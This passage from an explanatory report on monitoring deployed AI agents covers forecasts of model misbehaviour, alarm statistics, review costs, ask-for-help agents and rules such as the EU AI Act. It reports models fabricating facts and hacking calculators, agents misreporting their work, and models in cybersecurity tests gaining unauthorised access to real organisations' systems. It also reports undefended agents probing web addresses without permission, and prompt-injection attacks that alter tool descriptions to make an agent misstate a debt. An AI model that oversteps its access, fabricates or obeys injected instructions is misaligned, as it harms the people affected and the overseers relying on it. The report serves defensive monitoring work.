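| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers fixed these predictions after the release but before they looked at the observed rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecast for GPT-5.4 and retrospective tests of earlier models.

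However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor worked about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more useful when behaviour changed, beating that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those cases matter most to an operator who wants early warning of a harmful shift.

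The large errors for GPT-5.4 were also in the dangerous direction. According to the published figures, nine predictions were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. The operator could allow for this by multiplying each prediction by a safety factor based on past errors. A factor of 3.6 would have covered 19 of the 20 behaviours, but calculator hacking would have needed a factor of 21.

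Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They could check this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, since any difference from the real rates must come mainly from the replay. When they removed this source of error, the largest remaining error was about a factor of 2.5. Comparing predicted and real rates would not reveal grading errors that affect both equally. For example, if the grading model overlooks half of all lies in both sets of conversations, the prediction can look accurate even though both rates are too low.

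The method assumes that future conversations will resemble the old ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested what happens when they don't, using public conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict the behaviour of much newer models. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, surprisingly good for data two or three years old. But for six behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. The old conversations were mostly short chats, so they contained few situations in which an agent might misreport its work.

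### Simulating tools and changed environments

Replaying an agent's task is harder than replaying a chat, because someone has to supply the results of its tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools. They gave this second model the original run, a copy of the program code from the time of that run, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to some services.

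They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. A separate model was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information. When the simulator had all the extra information, that rose to 49.5%, so the model could no longer tell them apart. Replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 also gave rates of unwanted behaviour similar to those in the original runs. The paper includes predictions for the next model, GPT-5.5, but doesn't compare them with later observations.

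A simulated environment also depends on assumptions that can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that test environments described to its models as offline were connected to the internet. In 6 of 141,006 test runs, the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

These replays were meant to reproduce the expected environment, but an operator could also change the simulation on purpose. Suppose the retailer lists five changes, such as outdated tracking data or misleading help pages, and runs 300 simulated claims under each. If the agent fails on at most 9 of the 300 claims under each change, an exact calculation puts its risk of failure below about 7% in all five environments, with 97.5% confidence. The bound also covers any mixture in which each claim is affected by only one of the five changes.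 It doesn't cover claims affected by two changes at once, which may be much harder.

This would be a worst-case evaluation over a short list of environments. It would avoid the huge state space because the simulator produces the next state and the evaluator only scores the finished run. Its weakness is that nobody can compare an invented environment with real records, whereas Williams and colleagues did this for the expected environment. If the simulated courier is more helpful than a real one would be after the same change, the bound will be too low.

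## What should an alarm lead to?

A bound or an alarm gives the operator a number, but the operator still has to decide what to do. If the refund agent's worst-case risk comes out at 17%, the calculation doesn't settle whether staff should read more decisions or switch the agent off. That depends on what the number is evidence of, what a mistake costs and what the response costs. (The retailer's figures are still invented.)

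### Matching the response to the evidence

The mildest response is to review more decisions. Staff can also require a person's approval before certain actions take effect, narrow the range of tasks the agent handles, or suspend it. The table lists a suggested first response to each kind of evidence.

| Finding | What it shows | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The worst-case risk is above the limit | A further shift could cause harm, but nothing has necessarily changed yet | Review more decisions at random |
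| The measured shift exceeds the tolerated shift | The bound no longer rules out a risk above the limit, but the shift may be harmless | Review the kinds of request that have become more common, and require approval for the most expensive ones |
| Live losses are higher than in the reference data | The agent is doing worse than before, perhaps still within the limit | Find out where the mistakes occur and require approval for those tasks, or stop giving them to the agent |
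| Live losses are above the limit | The agent is causing more harm than the retailer accepts | Suspend the agent, or keep it only on tasks where it still meets the limit |

Reviewing decisions after they take effect mostly provides information, because the money has already gone out. Requiring approval beforehand prevents mistakes but makes customers wait. A retailer that is unsure whether anything is wrong usually needs information first.

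### How likely is an alarm to be true?

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 deployed systems for a year and harmful shifts occur in 10 of them. Its monitor detects 80% of the harmful shifts and raises false alarms on 5% of the other 990 systems. That gives 8 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of the alarms are real.

The monitor has kept its guarantee, which limits the probability of an alarm when there is no harmful shift. The operator wants to know the probability of a harmful shift when there is an alarm, which also depends on how common such shifts are. If π is the share of systems with a harmful shift, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

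$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If 100 of the 1,000 systems had harmful shifts, the same monitor's alarms would be right 64% of the time. With 10 harmful shifts and a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would be right 45% of the time. The guaranteed false-alarm rate is only an upper limit, and some of the betting monitors described earlier raised no false alarms in tests. A retailer with a single agent can't measure π, so it has to rely on other companies' records or a rough guess.

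A second test on fresh data makes it much more likely that an alarm is real. If staff respond to each alarm by collecting new decisions and running an independent test with the same error rates, about 6.4 true alarms and 2.5 false ones remain, so 72% are real. However, the two tests together detect only 64% of harmful shifts. These results are a good argument for graded responses, because a first alarm can justify a check that takes little effort even though the alarm is probably false.

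### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose staff can check a refund before the money goes out. The check costs c, catches a share k of mistakes, and each mistake would cost h. If the decision is wrong with probability p, the check is worthwhile when

$$p\,k\,h > c.$$

If a check costs €2 and catches two thirds of mistakes, and a mistake costs €40, the check is worthwhile when the decision has more than a 7.5% chance of being wrong. At the agent's usual error rate of 2%, a check saves only about €0.53 on average. But requests without an order number have an error rate of 11%, so they are worth checking even without an alarm. So is a €5,000 refund with as little as a 0.06% chance of being wrong.

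The probability in this rule should be a realistic estimate. If the retailer used the worst-case risk of 17% instead, it would spend €10,000 checking all 5,000 weekly decisions and save about €2,700 in a normal week.

Reviews after the fact are worth paying for when they let staff act sooner. If the error rate has risen from 2% to 12%, the agent makes 500 extra mistakes a week, costing €20,000. If an alarm has a 14% chance of being real, the expected loss is €2,800 a week. Another 500 reviews cost €1,000, so they pay for themselves if they shorten the expected delay before staff act by more than about two and a half days.

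Suppose giving all the requests to staff would cost an extra €12,500 a week. The first alarm doesn't justify this, but a second, independent alarm does, because it raises the expected loss to about €14,400.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Whether the operator should wait for a check before acting depends partly on whether a mistake can be undone. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, B the value of a correct action, H the loss from a permanent mistake, and w the loss from waiting for a check that catches every mistake. Acting at once is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average, while waiting is worth (1 − p)B − w, so the operator should wait when pH > w. If staff can undo the mistake later, with a loss of r instead of H, the condition becomes pr > w.

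If the error rate is 2% and waiting costs €1, the retailer should delay a €200 payment that it can't recall, because the expected loss is €4. It shouldn't delay a payment that it can recall for €5, because the expected cost of correcting it is €0.10.

Permanent harm also makes it dangerous to use the observed error rate as p. If the agent has handled 10,000 cases without a disaster, the observed rate is zero, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.03%. For a disaster that would cost €1 million, the expected loss could be as high as €300 per case, so checking for a failure nobody has seen may be justified. The retailer could also remove the possibility by giving the agent no access to payments above €500, which seems better than trying to estimate such a small probability.

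### Agents that ask for help

An agent could also trigger closer oversight itself. Plaut argues that people can't supervise every action of a growing number of AI systems, and often couldn't respond quickly enough. He proposes that agents recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives. The refund agent might hold the payment and tell the customer that a colleague will reply.

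In Plaut and co-workers' theorem about agents that can ask a mentor questions, the agent's *regret* is the total reward by which it falls short of the mentor. Both regret and the number of questions the agent asks grow more slowly than the number of steps.

This limits permanent mistakes in particular. Suppose the mentor earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and a permanent mistake reduces the agent's reward to 0 from then on. If the agent makes such a mistake in the first half of T steps with probability q, its expected regret is at least qT/2. If expected regret were at most √T, q could be at most 2% over 10,000 steps and 0.2% over a million. The theorem doesn't guarantee that rate, but if regret grows more slowly than T, q must approach zero as T increases.

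The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, who must always be available. It depends on the similarity assumptions described earlier and also requires that the policies the agent has to learn aren't too complex. Plaut says the algorithm isn't intended for practical use.

In later work with Liaw, he replaces the mentor with a safe fallback action that always earns a reward of 0. The agent starts from a familiar situation in which its trained policy does well, and acts only in situations that aren't too far from that one. Its regret again grows more slowly than the number of steps, this time compared with the best possible policy. But the proof requires that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar, and that each situation arises independently of the previous ones. The second condition rules out long tasks like the parcel claims.

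Experiments on asking for help have had mixed results. In the CoinRun game, standard novelty detectors did no better than random requests. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so agents that were stuck asked more often. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm. An agent that quickly did something destructive would finish before it asked.

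For language models, he and co-workers tried an instruction telling the agent to quit when it can't rule out harm or needs more information. They tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, and another model scored the results from 0 to 3. Average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment doesn't show whether quitting helped or whether any reminder about safety would have worked as well. Still, the instruction has almost no downside, so the retailer could use it alongside an outside monitor.

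### Restrictions based on past behaviour

Two designs from 2026 tie restrictions directly to measured or estimated risk. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call before an agent makes it. The system is meant mainly to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

RATION has two levels of response. It blocks any call that breaks a rule in the user's request, such as a spending limit, or that uses a tool not listed for that type of task. It also counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the text the agent processes. If one of these counts exceeds its 95th percentile in earlier harmless runs, RATION holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half.

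By design, about 5% of ordinary runs will exceed each threshold, so up to 15% could face at least one interruption. The thresholds also can't stop a persistent agent. If the first limit is 20 calls, the agent can reach 100 after four interruptions.

The table compares agents with and without RATION on four security benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without → with | Tasks completed when not attacked, without → with |
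|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

These results are strong, but most of the protection came from the fixed rules. On AgentDyn, the rules taken from the user's request cut successful attacks to 9.1%, and the list of permitted tools cut them to 5.9%. The thresholds based on past behaviour brought the figure down to 1.4%, while task completion without attacks fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. In the telecommunications part of DTap, the thresholds didn't reduce successful attacks.

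A smaller test is closer to an ordinary distribution shift. When a requested web page was missing, undefended agents often began to probe other addresses without permission, and 83.3% of their runs were unsafe. No runs with RATION were unsafe, but the test had only 12 tasks, so the true unsafe rate with RATION could be as high as about 22% (95% upper bound).

Du and colleagues also let attackers adapt to the system. In the telecommunications tasks, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Every successful adaptive attack altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which the design treats as trustworthy. In one case, a false billing rule led the agent to report a debt of $75.89 as $80.00. The tool call was correct, so RATION had nothing to block. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2%.

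The thresholds depend on suitable reference data. When Du and colleagues calibrated the system on artificial requests instead of requests from the ASB benchmark, its task completion rate on ASB without attacks fell from 80.0% to 48.3%.

### Restrictions based on estimated risk

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a more ambitious design. It uses a system's observed behaviour to infer separate hidden risk levels for its data, hardware and model, and compares each level with its own budget. The higher the estimated risk, the stronger the restriction can be. Restrictions include removing a data source, reducing computing power and requiring human approval.

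Their worked example is an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. It usually answers cautiously, but it confidently says that two drugs need no special monitoring, without citing a source. The monitor had given such an answer a probability of only 4%, so it flags the answer for investigation. It also estimates a 97.7% probability of elevated data risk.

If this probability is between 30% and 90%, the system disables an unreliable source. Above 90%, it also requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. Banerjee and Raju justify acting before anyone knows whether the answer was wrong, partly on the grounds that the restriction is reversible and aimed at the likely cause. That principle is sensible for the retailer too, but they chose all the probabilities for illustration and report no experiments.

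The paper proves many guarantees, but under demanding assumptions. One guarantee is that all three risks stay within budget for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, if the system estimates the probability of exceeding each budget accurately enough. With δ = 5% and 52 weekly steps, dividing δ equally allows each budget about a 0.03% chance of being exceeded each week. Confirming such a small probability directly would take more than 9,000 independent weeks without a violation. The bound on detection delay assumes that the monitor's model uses the correct new behaviour as soon as the change occurs, which an operator can't arrange for an unexpected shift.

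A simpler result helps with choosing restrictions. Suppose a restriction lowers total risk by at least b on average when it works and raises it by at most a when it doesn't. Expected risk won't rise if the restriction works with probability at least a/(a + b). If b is six percentage points and a is three, it is enough for the restriction to work a third of the time.

RATION has good test results, but it counts activity and does not estimate risk. CENTRY estimates risk but has not been tested. Neither calculates worst-case risk over a set of changed environments.

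### What the rules require

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. They must also design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring generally counts as high-risk, but refund decisions probably don't.

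The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Act doesn't require a worst-case bound or a particular false-alarm rate. Its closest requirement is testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets in advance. It also doesn't set a probability at which an alarm is a reason to suspend a system, so a lender whose alarms are right 14% of the time would have to use its own judgement.

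In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards institute NIST is voluntary. It recommends monitoring systems in use, planning for incidents and having a way to deactivate a system that doesn't perform as intended, but it sets no numerical threshold either. Banerjee and Raju point out that the Act and the framework treat risk management as a continuing process but provide no method for inferring risk from observed behaviour.

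### Clearing an alarm

Staff shouldn't clear an alarm just because the numbers improve the following week. Before they return the agent to normal operation, they need new reference data, a new bound and a written explanation of why the old problem no longer applies.

The new data should come from after the change or repair. Suppose the agent's error rate has risen to 12% and staff add 1,000 new decisions to the original 10,000. The combined rate is only 2.9%, which hides the problem. If the agent is suspended, staff can let it propose decisions without carrying them out and compare its proposals with their own, though this won't show how customers would react to the agent.

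Suppose staff repair the upload form that damaged photographs, review 1,000 new decisions and find 30 wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the risk is below about 7.3% with 97.5% confidence. This meets the 10% limit, so staff can put the agent back into service. But the tolerated density ratio is about 1.4, down from 3.0 before launch, so until staff have reviewed more decisions, a smaller shift should trigger an alarm.

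Staff must also avoid repeating the test until the agent passes, because each repeat is another chance to wrongly clear an agent that exceeds the limit. If they test more than once, they can divide the allowed error among the tests or use an anytime-valid bound, as with repeated checks for an alarm.

The written reason should explain what changed and why the new data cover it. If a Christmas promotion made requests without an order number more common, and the agent handled them as well as before, staff can add the new mix to the reference data. If they can't find a cause but the new reviews are good, the alarm may well have been false. In that case, the retailer could lift the restrictions but keep the extra reviews for a few more weeks.
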